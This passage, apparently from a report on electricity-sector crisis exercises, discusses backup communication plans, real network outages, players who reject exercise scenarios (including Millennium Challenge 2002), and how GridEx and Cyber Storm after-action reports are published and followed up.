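The rule for when to switch channels matters more than the order of the channels. Suppose the utility gets no answer on the hotline and switches to a satellite phone, while the coordinator keeps trying the hotline with its own satellite phone switched off. The two never make contact. A good plan includes a rule such as "after ten minutes without an answer, both sides turn on their satellite phones", and sets a time to check the next channel if that fails too.

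Channels lower in the plan usually carry less information. Engineers can send a diagram of a substation by chat, but over a poor radio link they may manage only a breaker number and the word "open". Somebody has to decide beforehand which messages to send that way. The plan also needs a way to check who is speaking, such as a code word, because an operator should be suspicious of a request to close a breaker that comes from an unknown satellite phone number.

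### What each backup depends on

| Channel | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | A working carrier and an access code or registered phone | The carrier's network goes down |
| Satellite phone | A charged battery, an active subscription, a clear view of the sky and usually a ground station | The user is indoors, or the ground station loses power or its telephone link |
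| Private radio | The company's own towers, with backup power and links between them | Towers run out of fuel, or crews from elsewhere have different radios |
| High-frequency radio | A transmitter, a suitable antenna and a trained operator at each end | A solar storm disrupts the signal, or nobody is listening on the right frequency |
| Separate messaging accounts | Internet access, a charged phone and a login | Mobile data fails, or the accounts turn out to use the company's login service |

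Priority calling moves a call ahead of ordinary ones when a network is crowded. CISA runs one such service for landlines and another for mobile phones. They are useful after an earthquake, when many people call home at once, but they don't help a user whose carrier has failed completely.

Many satellite phones avoid only part of this problem. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) points out that many depend on ground stations and commercial carriers. Planners assume those are down in a "black sky event", EPRI's term for a very long, widespread blackout. Some satellite systems can relay a call from one satellite to another, but a call to an ordinary telephone still has to come down to a ground station and cross the normal telephone network. Calls between two satellite phones on the same system are therefore more reliable than calls from a satellite phone to a desk phone.

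Private radio gives a utility the most control because the utility owns the towers and decides how much fuel to keep there. But it may lease the lines between the towers from a telephone company. If those lines fail, crews near one tower may be able to talk to each other but not to the control room.

High-frequency radio needs no equipment between the two ends, because its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres. CISA coordinates SHARES, a network of government and industry stations that can pass messages this way. Operators have to change frequency as conditions change between day and night, and the links carry little data. A severe solar storm, one of the events that can justify a grid security emergency, can also disrupt the signals.

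Messaging accounts outside the company's systems are the cheapest option and probably the best one against an intruder who reads email. But someone has to control who joins each group. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group after one of them had added a journalist by mistake. The encryption worked, but the journalist could read the messages as a member of the group.

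### Four channels that two failures can silence

The following plan is invented, but a sensible utility might make each of its choices. The office has its own generator, and the company buys internet and mobile service from the same carrier. A "yes" means the channel stops working if the item at the top of the column fails.

| Channel | Carrier | Company login | Office generator |
|---|---|---|---|
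| Primary: office chat and calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternate: company mobile phones | Yes | No | No |
| Contingency: separate messaging app on those phones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emergency: radio with its base station in the office | No | No | Yes |

If the carrier fails, the first three channels all fail at once. The messaging app comes from a different supplier, but its messages travel over the same mobile network. The IT department also connected the app to the company login, perhaps so that departing staff would lose access automatically. A login failure would therefore stop both the app and the office chat.

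In a blackout, the loss of the generator as well would silence the radio. Two failures are then enough to cut all four channels. If the carrier and the generator each had a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance of losing everything would be:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

If four channels had nothing in common and each had a 10 percent chance of failing, all four would fail together only 1 time in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Total failure is a hundred times more likely under the listed plan.

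The utility could improve it cheaply by putting the messaging app on phones from a second carrier and giving the app its own passwords. Three things would then have to fail, and the chance of that would be 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the two carriers are separate, but they may rent space on the same masts or run their cables through the same tunnel.

The failures are also unlikely to be independent in a long blackout, the case that matters most to a power company. A blackout can drain the batteries at both carriers' masts and use up the office's diesel, so one event can cause all three failures. A pair of satellite phones that staff can charge from a car would then help more than a third mobile carrier.

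### What GridEx and Cyber Storm found

Communications have come up repeatedly in GridEx, and the recommendations have gradually become more specific. Published accounts of GridEx V, in 2019, focus more on natural gas and emergency orders than on communications. GridEx VI, in 2021, produced the warning that poor communications could practically stop the restoration of power.

Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, told Utility Dive that the GridEx VI report "is not implying that there are no backups", since utilities have satellite phones and mobile radios. The open questions were how much help the government could give and how much companies should handle alone. Wales expected to work on these questions before the next GridEx.

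GridEx VII, in 2023, went further by taking out the main facility behind the hotline that connects reliability coordinators in the United States and Canada. In response, NERC planned to strengthen the hotline's backup, according to Daily Energy Insider. The report also recommended more infrastructure to carry voice and data between control centers, and that the E-ISAC look into a satellite-phone directory for the chief executives on the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council.

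By 2025, the organizers had made backup channels an explicit objective. SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* lists the aim of documenting the current state of communications technology and finding where PACE plans need strengthening, at regional, national and international levels. That is a sensible place to start, but it suggests that 14 years after the first GridEx, nobody had a complete picture of the communications technology the industry owned.

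The 2023 measures would have helped the coordinators talk to each other and the executives reach each other. Neither was designed to connect the two groups, which may explain why NERC asked for better communication between them in its report on GridEx VIII.

The final report on Cyber Storm II, held in 2008, included the need for reliable and tested crisis communication tools among its main findings. None of the eight main findings CISA lists for Cyber Storm IX is about backup channels. Several are about how organizations share information, but the difficulty there was mostly in deciding what to tell whom.

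The format of these exercises makes backup channels hard to test. Players receive injects and use online exercise tools at their desks, so they need a working internet connection to take part. Exercise control can announce that email is down, but it can't switch off a real company's email, and it must be able to reach everyone if a real emergency interrupts play. A player who should be outside using a satellite phone can therefore easily use the desk phone instead.

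The organizers could reserve ordinary phones for exercise control and real emergencies, and have observers record any other use as a failure. Players would have to pass real messages over their backup channels for an hour, and the organizers could count how many arrived correctly. This would take some time in a two-day exercise, but it would produce better evidence than asking players whether they have satellite phones.

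### What happened when real networks failed

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian carrier Rogers lost its mobile, home telephone and internet services for about a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traced it to an upgrade in which staff removed a filter from a router's settings. A flood of routing data then overwhelmed the core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic.

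Rogers engineers managed their equipment over that same core network, so they couldn't reach the routers remotely. Many also depended on Rogers phones to talk to each other. They needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Some customers had trouble reaching 911, even when a rival's mast was nearby, because their phones stayed connected to Rogers masts that were still transmitting but had no working network behind them.

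Debit-card payments also failed across Canada because Interac, which runs the payment network, relied on Rogers. The case strongly supports the warning about shared carriers, because a household or company that bought both its internet and mobile service from Rogers could not use one as a backup for the other. After the outage, Canadian carriers agreed to help each other with emergency roaming, and Rogers set out to separate its mobile and fixed-line core networks.

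Results were more mixed in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, when the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw traffic in Portugal fall by about half almost at once and by about 90 percent within five hours, as batteries ran down. Even SIRESP, Portugal's dedicated radio network for the emergency services, had failures. Many people got their news from battery-powered radios, but could not use them to reply.

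Even so, operators had restored the transmission grid in Portugal by shortly after midnight and in Spain by about four in the morning. This counts against the strongest version of the GridEx VI finding, because it shows that restoration can continue when public networks fail badly, presumably because grid operators have their own communications. But nobody had attacked the operators' control systems, so they could still use them and needed fewer calls. If they couldn't trust their screens during a blackout, they would rely far more on voice channels.

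Ordinary mistakes can also cause such losses in the electricity industry. The title of NERC's June 2026 lesson on lost telecommunications attributes the loss to a lack of contractor oversight, a risk that tables of backup channels rarely list. A utility can pay for two separate lines and still lose both if it lets one contractor work on them at the same time.

On 12 November 2026, users in the Americas began losing access to Microsoft's Exchange Online, the email service behind work accounts in Outlook. By early afternoon, the tracking site Downdetector had more than 120,000 reports of trouble with Outlook, according to CityNews' *Widespread outage hits Outlook, other Microsoft apps* (2026). Downdetector counts complaints, so the number of people affected is unknown. The State of Michigan warned that its replies to emails might be late.

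A separate fault had affected Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, in North America that morning. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft declared it fixed about 45 minutes before announcing the email problem. A company with Teams as its primary channel and Outlook as its alternate could have lost them one after the other that day.

During the email outage, messaging and online meetings in Teams largely kept working, but calendars and scheduling did not, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). This is a problem for a crisis team, because meeting links are often in the calendar. Microsoft's status page also seemed unreachable for some users, though the company offered a public page for administrators who couldn't log in.

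Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that email was down for almost 24 hours, which Microsoft later attributed to three separate problems happening at once. A Microsoft executive confirmed that it was not a security breach. Companies therefore only had to cope with lost email and could use Teams without worrying that an intruder was in the meeting.

### Why the gaps persist

Officials mention cost more openly than any other obstacle. Manny Cancel, who then ran the E-ISAC, said of the GridEx VII recommendations that "they require funding", and Daily Energy Insider lists the extra voice and data infrastructure among the most expensive of them. A backup network earns nothing while normal networks are working, and a utility usually has to persuade a regulator that customers should pay for it.

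It is also becoming less realistic for utilities to own every communication link they use. The Department of Energy notes that commercial communications are "often the best or the only viable option" for connecting small, scattered power sources such as solar installations. Much of that equipment lies outside utilities' own networks, and companies that control many small sources as a group add more outside connections. A utility can give its main substations a private radio link, but it could hardly do so for every solar roof in its territory.

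Equipment that staff rarely use tends to fail when they need it. A satellite phone may have a flat battery or an expired subscription, and the only person who knows how to dial from it may be on holiday. A routine monthly call would reveal most of these problems at very little cost. The call should go to the organization the utility would need in a crisis, so that it tests the equipment at both ends.

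Contact lists also become outdated as staff change jobs. A satellite-phone directory is especially hard to maintain because nobody notices a wrong number until the normal phones fail. Each organization needs a paper copy, which will be out of date as soon as someone gets a new phone.

Incompatible tools are harder to fix because no organization can solve the problem alone. One utility may have approved a messaging app that a neighbouring utility's security department forbids, and two radio systems may use different frequencies or encryption. EPRI adds that satellite phones lack built-in conference calling and don't connect with utilities' primary and backup systems. A coordinator warning ten utilities might have to call each one separately, and the last would get the warning long after the first.

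EPRI said in 2025 that no coordinated nationwide system existed. It proposed that the industry first agree on a design and specification, then use them to plan how to build and run the system. In the meantime, neighbouring organizations can at least compare their PACE plans to see whether, for example, one relies on reaching the other by a satellite phone that the other doesn't have.

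## When players reject the scenario

A player told that the hotline, mobile phones and radio have all failed may answer that this could never happen. Emergency planners call this fighting the scenario. Scenario denial covers any case in which players dispute or ignore an exercise's premises instead of responding to them. When this happens, organizers who wanted to learn what a utility does without telephones don't find out.

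### Denial and correction

Players deny a scenario most bluntly when they call an event impossible. A plant manager might say that no intruder could reach the turbine controls because they aren't connected to the internet, and then wait for the next question.

Other players accept the attack but assume that a safeguard stopped it. This is easier to miss, because "we would switch to the backup" sounds like a decision even when the scenario has destroyed the backup. Players may also wait for help that the scenario has removed, such as repair crews from a neighbouring utility that is also blacked out.

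Players can also avoid deciding by asking for more reports until the facilitator moves on. Waiting is sometimes right, so the facilitator needs to ask how long the players would wait and what they would do then. A director who would give the crew until two o'clock and then cut the power has made a decision, unlike one who would only "monitor the situation".

A technical correction is different from a rejection of the scenario. If the planners write an inject in which breaker 12 opens at a substation with only eight breakers, the engineer who points this out is helping them. She can name the wrong fact and is ready to carry on once they change the number. Corrections that would make the whole problem disappear are harder to judge, because a player in denial wants the same result.

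### Why players do it

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists the ways professional military wargames fail. The team started from games its members remembered and used design theory to organize the list, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. In the team's view, a game works only while players willingly accept its limits, and several things can end that willingness.

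Professional pride is one reason players reject a scenario. An engineer who spent ten years on a backup system may hear "the backup has failed" as a judgement on her work. Weuve and colleagues note that military services strongly tie their self-worth to certain missions, and that designs that go against these norms meet more resistance.

Players may also fear blame. They often behave differently when officials from their own organization are watching, or when they know outsiders will read the report. A manager who admits that an attack would have shut the control room for a day creates a record that a regulator might ask about, so it is safer to say the attack couldn't have worked.

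Players sometimes have good reason to reject a scenario. An inject may skip a step that any technician would notice, or players may lose without seeing why. Weuve and colleagues suggest telling players beforehand roughly which outcomes are possible and how likely they are. Players are then more willing to attribute an unlikely result to bad luck than to suspect the organizers of rigging it.

Planners can also give players a decision that they lack the authority to make. A shift supervisor who has to decide whether to black out a hospital district may correctly say that it isn't her decision. The planners should either invite someone who has that authority or tell her that she has it for the exercise.

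Well-documented public cases of players rejecting the scenario in GridEx, Cyber Storm or Locked Shields are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that it rarely happens, because these exercises rely heavily on participants to report what went wrong, and few would volunteer that they had disputed the scenario. Locked Shields probably leaves less room for argument, since defenders can see that the server is down.

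### Millennium Challenge 2002: when the organizers overrule a player

In the best-documented dispute, at Millennium Challenge 2002, the organizers rejected what a player had done. This US military exercise lasted three weeks and involved 13,500 people. Congress had required it, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess "Rapid Decisive Operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with the help of superior information.

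Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, Red. Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officials for *Millennium Challenge* and found that the distrust had begun a year earlier. In the 2001 exercise, the controllers told Van Riper that the American side, Blue, had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them, much as a utility manager might assume that the backup took over. The command promised Van Riper free play the next time.

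In 2002, Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion, so he struck first. He fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's count he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper remembered it taking five or ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had real troops waiting to rehearse a landing, so he told the exercise controllers to refloat the fleet.

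Van Riper set out his objections that August in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Kernan defended the exercise at a press briefing a month later, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The table compares their positions. The organizers' reasons in the last two rows come from Van Riper's account.

| What control did | Organizers' reason | Van Riper's objection |
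|---|---|---|
| Counted only four ships as destroyed | The landing with live troops had to go ahead | Control chose the number that let Blue continue |
| Barred Red from using chemical weapons | Transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the landing couldn't wait for contamination to clear | Red's agreed character included using them if Blue invaded |
| Restricted Red's attacks at night | Too few staff to run full play around the clock | One version of the rules let Blue start ground combat but not Red |
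| Made Red's troops surrender on two of four islands | Blue was too weak to attack all four and needed to focus its planning | Nobody could then tell whether the design, Blue's intelligence or the simulation was at fault |

Kernan had a serious technical argument about the ships. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. Blue's ships therefore sat just offshore instead of over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had started firing at civilian aircraft and shipping. The Navy complained to Kernan, "We never fight this way."

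According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer who assessed the damage learned that the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by such a missile and found that Blue would have lost one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*. This was a good technical correction because he changed one fact and worked out how the result would change. It doesn't settle the matter, since nobody seems to have done the same for the fleet's position, and a fleet over the horizon might have survived.

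The organizers were less convincing about chemical weapons because their reason kept changing. On 29 July, the exercise director told Van Riper that using nerve gas didn't fit his character's mindset. Three days later, control said that Blue's response would be too secret for the exercise. In September, Kernan gave the reason about the aircraft, which is the best of the three. He said Van Riper hadn't known about such constraints because he had wanted to see only Red's side.

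From 29 July, the director sent instructions directly to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper then stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. Blue went on to achieve most of its objectives. Because Blue's sensors couldn't find the Red commander, control scripted his location every day from 5 August and scripted his death on 9 August.

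Kernan insisted in September that "We did not preconceive anything." Zenko quotes the command's own final report as saying that control eventually constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". Both statements may be true, since control seems to have scripted much of the exercise during play, one ruling at a time, to protect the landing. Either way, Blue's success after 29 July is very weak evidence that the concept would work against a real enemy. Kernan was more cautious about the results than his critics suggest. Zenko writes that officials claimed every major concept had been a success, but at the briefing Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones.

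Control had a good reason to continue, because the troops were available only briefly. But it could have recorded the sinking as a result, stopped play and started the landing as a separate exercise with a new fleet. Someone other than Kernan should also have made the ruling, since his command had developed the concept under test. *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, an article on national-security games, calls this kind of influence by a game's sponsor or senior players a conflict of interest.

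U.S. Naval Institute (2002) describes an older case, in which Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway and lost several carriers, but the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the planners. Japan then lost the real battle. In the American exercise, B. B. Bell, the general who commanded Blue and lost the fleet, did learn from the exercise. He told Zenko that he later set up at least 20 red teams of his own.

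### How planners keep players in the scenario

Planners can prevent many objections by asking engineers who won't be playing to check every step of the attack and look for any missing step that would let a player dismiss the rest.

Most exercises also need a stated rule that players accept the scenario. NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide* tells players, under the heading "Don't fight the scenario", to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented. It explains that some artificial features are necessary to finish on time. Players may use only existing assets, so they can't invent a spare generator. The guide also says that no decision will set a precedent or count as the organization's final position, which should reduce the fear of blame.

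A facilitator can use such a rule to silence someone who has found a real mistake. The New York form partly addresses this by having players rate afterwards, from 1 to 5, whether the scenario was plausible and realistic. A low score doesn't identify what was wrong, so organizers also need a written log of objections. Weuve and colleagues cite an estimate by Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately.

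The alternative attack routes and locally adapted injects of Cyber Storm IX also give players less to object to. Local tailoring makes a scenario more believable, but a planner who shares the players' pride may remove the event they most need to face.

A failure that lasts an hour is easy to believe but probably tests only what staff already do well. If planners take away both control centers, the telephones and every neighbouring utility for a month, many players will stop taking the scenario seriously. Planners should start from the decision they want to see and choose the mildest failure that forces it. Disabling the main control center is enough to test whether a utility warns its neighbours, but testing whether it can run without control-system visibility requires disabling the backup too.

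Some premises are worth testing even if nobody can show that they are likely. Planners should present these openly as assumptions, as CISA does when it asks utilities to plan for an intruder who is already inside. Players can respond to "assume you have lost both centers until four o'clock" without agreeing that it would happen. Stating assumptions openly may also help with AI emergencies, which few players have experienced.

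### "Our backup control center would survive"

In an invented example, an exercise is meant to show how a utility would operate without either of its control centers. At 10:00, players learn from an inject that an intruder has used a stolen administrator's password to wipe the servers at the main center. At 10:20, they learn from another that the backup center's servers have failed too. The operations director objects that the backup would survive because it is 60 kilometres away and has its own servers and generator.

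Exercise control should first ask what the two centers share. If the same password works at both, the director's facts are true but irrelevant, since an attacker with that password can log in to both centers however far apart they are. In that case, control should keep the inject and explain why.

If the director can show that the backup uses separate accounts, which the stolen password doesn't open, control should accept the correction. Control can still produce the same effect by another route that the planners prepared earlier. For example, in the scenario a contractor has damaged the cables that carry data from the substations to the backup center, so the operators can't see the grid even though the servers there are running.

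If the director has a good answer to that as well, control shouldn't invent a third disaster, because the players would reasonably conclude that nothing they say matters. Control can ask them to assume the loss for four hours, or let the backup survive and test something else, depending on how much the exercise needs a blind control room.

Control also has to rule quickly. If 40 people wait through a half-hour argument, the exercise loses 20 hours of their time. When nobody can settle the facts in about five minutes, the inject should stand for the day and the objection should go into the log:

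- **Claim:** the backup center would keep working after an attack on the main one.
- **Evidence:** separate building, servers and generator; nobody present knew about the accounts.
- **Ruling:** both centers are down until 16:00.
- **Follow-up:** the operations director will run a full shift from the backup, with the main center disconnected, within 60 days.

The follow-up is the most useful line. NERC's published lessons include real failures during a switch to backup systems, so the director could be wrong. If the test succeeds, next year's planners need a better attack. If it fails, the objection has led the utility to a fault that the exercise alone would have missed.

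### Denial as a finding

Planners may sometimes learn more from a player's denial than from the answer they wanted. A chief executive who calls an attack impossible during an exercise might also lose an hour disputing a real warning. Weuve and colleagues support this approach, arguing that analysts should treat a game's events as indicators of how players make decisions.

Something similar happened in a real control room before the blackout of August 2003. After the alarms failed at an Ohio utility, outsiders phoned its operators about problems on its lines. The operators' screens looked normal, and they didn't recognize how serious the situation was.

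An exercise is a poor imitation of a real warning, because players know that somebody invented the attack and can doubt it without consequence. A real warning may come with blank screens and a call from a crew, which could persuade a player who rejected the scenario in seconds. The most stubborn objector may also be the best engineer in the room, who objects because she knows the system and would react faster than anyone else in a real attack.

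Millennium Challenge offers some evidence on this question but doesn't settle it. The journalist who obtained Van Riper's report believes it foreshadowed the difficulties that US forces met in Iraq from 2003 (National Security Archive, 2024), and Red's use of couriers instead of radios does resemble the methods of later insurgents. But no enemy has sunk an American carrier group with speedboats, and the journalist made his judgement more than 20 years later, knowing how the war had gone.

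Better evidence would have to come from observing the same people in both situations. Organizers could record who rejected a premise, why, and whether the objection turned out to be correct. Months later, they could send the same managers a realistic warning in an unannounced drill and time their first useful action. If managers who had made unfounded objections were consistently slower than the others across many organizations, there would be good reason to worry about a leader who denies the premise of an exercise. If they were just as fast, organizers should mostly respond to such denials by writing better injects.

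## What the published reports show and whether lessons are acted on

The log entry in the last example ended with a named person, a task and a 60-day deadline. An exercise changes very little unless somebody writes entries like that and follows up on them. Outsiders almost never see these entries and usually get only the public report, which leaves out most of the detail.

### From private notes to a public report

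Each organization's observers first record who called whom and when, and its lead planner turns these notes into an internal report. Under HSEEP, the method behind Cyber Storm, the organization should also write an improvement plan that gives each corrective action an owner and a completion date.

The organizers learn part of this through questionnaires and debriefs. They can write a restricted report for participants and may draw up an action plan for the whole industry. After GridEx VII, the executives from the tabletop met again in late March and agreed on the recommendations, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. The E-ISAC then worked on an action plan for companies and governments.

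The public report is usually the least detailed. According to the American Public Power Association, the one on GridEx VIII describes the scenario, gives participation figures, makes recommendations and lists improvements planned for GridEx IX.

Much of the detail in a utility's notes can be lost by the time the public report appears, as an invented example shows. A utility needs 50 minutes to reach its reliability coordinator by satellite phone because the battery is flat. The utility's notes identify the phone and the person who was supposed to charge it. Its improvement plan says to buy a spare battery by 1 March. The restricted report says that four of the region's 15 utilities couldn't reach the coordinator within half an hour. The public report recommends that utilities strengthen their backup communications. All four documents are accurate, but someone who reads only the public report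 can't tell whether the problem was confined to one utility or spread across the region, or whether anyone bought the spare battery.

### Labels and legal protection

The Traffic Light Protocol controls who sees which version. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current rules. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Label | Who may see the document | Exercise document that might carry it |
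|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Notes on a hole that an attacker could use today |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | A utility's improvement plan, sent to its regulator |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Advice that a security contractor may pass to its customers |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community | Detailed lessons for all utilities |
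| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public report |

CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022) is labelled TLP:WHITE and its successor TLP:CLEAR. FIRST only renamed the label, so the change doesn't mean that CISA became more open.

Whoever writes a document picks its TLP label, and recipients follow it by agreement. The label has no legal force, so TLP:AMBER on its own wouldn't block a freedom-of-information request. US law protects some of the contents separately. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, companies can voluntarily give the government information about weaknesses in their systems. If the information qualifies for protection, the government can't release it to the public or use it to regulate the company. A regulator who discovers the same weakness independently can still act on it.

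Section 215A of the Federal Power Act allows emergency orders and also lets FERC and the Energy Department withhold information they designate as critical electric infrastructure information. A designation lasts up to five years, and the agencies can renew it.

### How much should the public see?

Attackers can read public reports, and they could use a list of utilities that couldn't run without their control systems to choose targets. The organizers also depend on volunteers. CISA recruits companies by promising a no-fault environment, and a company whose failures were reported in the newspaper would probably skip the next exercise or send only its best people.

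NERC has nevertheless been open about some serious weaknesses. In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, it published GridEx VIII participants' concerns about their ability to protect equipment from drones, as Utility Dive reported. A hostile state presumably learned little from this, and the disclosure strengthened the industry's case for a change in the law. Organizers have less reason to publicize a weakness that only the utilities could fix.

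Britain's Exercise Cygnus is a strong argument for publishing exercise reports. In October 2016, officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper obtained it and well into the Covid-19 pandemic. Earlier publication might not have led to better preparation, but members of parliament and hospital managers would at least have known which weaknesses to ask about.

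Organizers could also publish results without naming anyone. The 2024 Locked Shields scores appeared in a thesis that identified the teams only by letters, and readers could still see how much the teams differed. Real utilities would be harder to disguise, since an attacker could probably identify one from details such as three million customers and a nuclear power station, so it would be safer to publish totals for a whole region.

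### What two public reports contain

The table compares what the public can learn about the latest GridEx and the latest Cyber Storm with a published report.

| Question | GridEx VIII | Cyber Storm IX |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Totals, and counts by state or province | Totals, and a list of participants |
| What was the attack? | Described | Described in technical detail |
| Who performed badly? | No utilities named in public accounts | No companies named as having missed the attack |
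| How long did responses take? | No times in public accounts | General complaints about delay, with no standard to compare them with |
| Which plans failed? | General gaps, such as unclear rules on drones | The national plan was poorly understood; companies' plans stay private |
| Were earlier problems corrected? | More small utilities took part, as earlier reports had recommended | No section on what became of the 2022 recommendations |

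NERC's participation map for GridEx VIII, reproduced by RTO Insider, shows a company that operates in several states only where it has its headquarters, so readers can't use it to tell which parts of the grid took part.

The Cyber Storm IX report is unusually informative about confusion inside the federal government, but its list of "key achievements" is much less convincing. CISA writes that the exercise strengthened participants' ability to respond, and supports this by saying that they practised their procedures. It also says the exercise validated the effort many organizations had put into preparing for cloud incidents. That may be true, but the report's first finding is that knowledge of cloud security varied widely.

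A footnote in the CISA report cites a September 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the audit's title, the National Cybersecurity Strategy "Needs to Address Information Sharing Performance Measures and Methods". Seven months later, the objectives of Cyber Storm IX still included no measure of information-sharing performance.

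### When organizers grade their own exercise

GridEx V achieved six of its seven objectives, according to NERC's *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination* (2020). These were to practise response plans, widen the local and regional response, work with the industries that electricity depends on, "improve communication", involve senior leaders and collect lessons. The exercise only partially achieved the seventh, which was to increase participation by the supply chain.

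Organizers meet most of these objectives just by holding the exercise. If executives attend the tabletop, NERC has engaged senior leadership, even if they make poor decisions. If every utility's plan had failed, NERC would still have exercised the plans, and it would have gathered more lessons than usual. NERC only partially achieved one objective, which anyone could check by counting suppliers.

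NERC marked "improve communication", which sounds like a change in performance, as achieved. Two years later, GridEx VI found that communication problems could practically stop the restoration of power. The two results may both be right, because an exercise can improve communication between people who still have telephones, and the second scenario took the telephones away. But readers can learn little from "achieved" when nobody has defined the conditions.

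NERC deserves some credit for publishing a partial failure. It based that finding on participants' feedback, which is a reasonable way to learn whether suppliers were missing but a poor test of whether the players would have kept the grid running.

### The recommendations that return

The table lists the main points that NERC or the press highlighted from the last four editions of GridEx.

| Edition | Recommendations and findings | What recurs |
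|---|---|---|
| GridEx V, 2019 | Review emergency response plans; include gas suppliers and pipeline operators in restoration planning and drills; coordinate better with other sectors | First edition in the table |
| GridEx VI, 2021 | Strengthen the electricity industry's operational coordination with others; lost communications could stop restoration | Coordination |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | Keep voice and data links working; plan for long market disruptions; improve coordination between governments and industry | Coordination and communications |
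| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Improve communication between reliability coordinators and the industry's coordinating council; clarify government help against drones; establish which power supplies military sites depend on | Coordination and communications |

When reports repeat the same advice, the most likely explanation is sometimes a lack of progress. Players in Cyber Storm found the National Cyber Incident Response Plan unclear in 2018, 2022 and 2024, and the government hadn't replaced the 2016 version in that time. Outsiders can see the cause because the plan is a public document with a date on it. They can't check in the same way whether utilities have improved their radios, so six years of repeated advice doesn't prove that the industry has ignored it.

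A recommendation can also recur because the scenario is harder. Cancel told Utility Dive that GridEx VI differed from earlier exercises because it "really tested the interdependence" between electricity and telecommunications. The scenario included a widespread loss of landlines and mobile phones. A utility that had bought satellite phones since 2019 could still have had more trouble communicating in 2021 than before.

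New participants have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 utilities take part in one exercise and 60 reach their coordinator in time. Two years later, 80 of the same 100 succeed, but 50 newcomers join and only 10 of them do. The overall success rate is still 60 percent (90 of 150), even though the returning utilities improved from 60 to 80 percent. Participation in GridEx VIII grew sharply, especially among small and medium-sized utilities, according to SecurityWeek (2025).

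The wording of the recommendations also contributes. Coordination can always be improved, so a recommendation to improve it will fit almost any exercise. The underlying problem may have changed from a missing backup for the coordinators' hotline to poor communication between coordinators and chief executives. It would be much easier to check whether anyone had followed a recommendation to test the backup hotline every month.

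### What has changed after GridEx

The electricity industry's cyber mutual assistance program is probably the best counterpart to Sheltered Harbor, the banks' data vaults. Utilities have long sent each other repair crews after storms, and the program applies the same idea to restoring computer systems after a major attack. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council developed it in response to earlier GridEx exercises. By 2019, it covered companies serving about 80 percent of US electricity customers and 75 percent of natural gas customers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*.

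The number of companies that had signed up doesn't show how many specialists would come. A storm usually leaves distant utilities undamaged, so they can spare their crews. A cyberattack might hit utilities across the country on the same day, and a company that suspects an intruder in its own network would be reluctant to send its best people to another utility.

The organizers could do much on their own to bring more small utilities into GridEx VIII by offering easier ways to take part. Recommendations that require money from a utility or a government decision are much harder for the E-ISAC to carry out, and public reports contain less about what happened to them.

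The law on drones shows how hard it is to credit an exercise with a change. An airspace security executive told Utility Dive that the annual US defence act, signed in December 2025, lets state and local police detect and stop credible drone threats. GridEx VIII had shown the need for such powers a month earlier, but Congress can't have written the act in response to the exercise's report, which came out the following March. The act gave the powers to the police, so a utility still has to call them and rely on them to arrive in time.

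NERC has claimed that GridEx helped in one real emergency. In the spring of 2020, Cancel said that lessons and procedures from the exercise had prepared the industry for COVID-19, particularly its plans for keeping essential work going. S&P Global also quotes Matthew Duncan of the E-ISAC, who credited the industry's consistent public messages to practice during GridEx II in 2013. This is plausible, since a utility that has rehearsed who speaks for it doesn't need to work that out in a pandemic. But nobody compared utilities that had taken part with those that hadn't, and many would have had continuity plans anyway. The pandemic also left control systems and telephones working, so it didn't test how utilities would cope without them.

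### Do exercises improve a real response?

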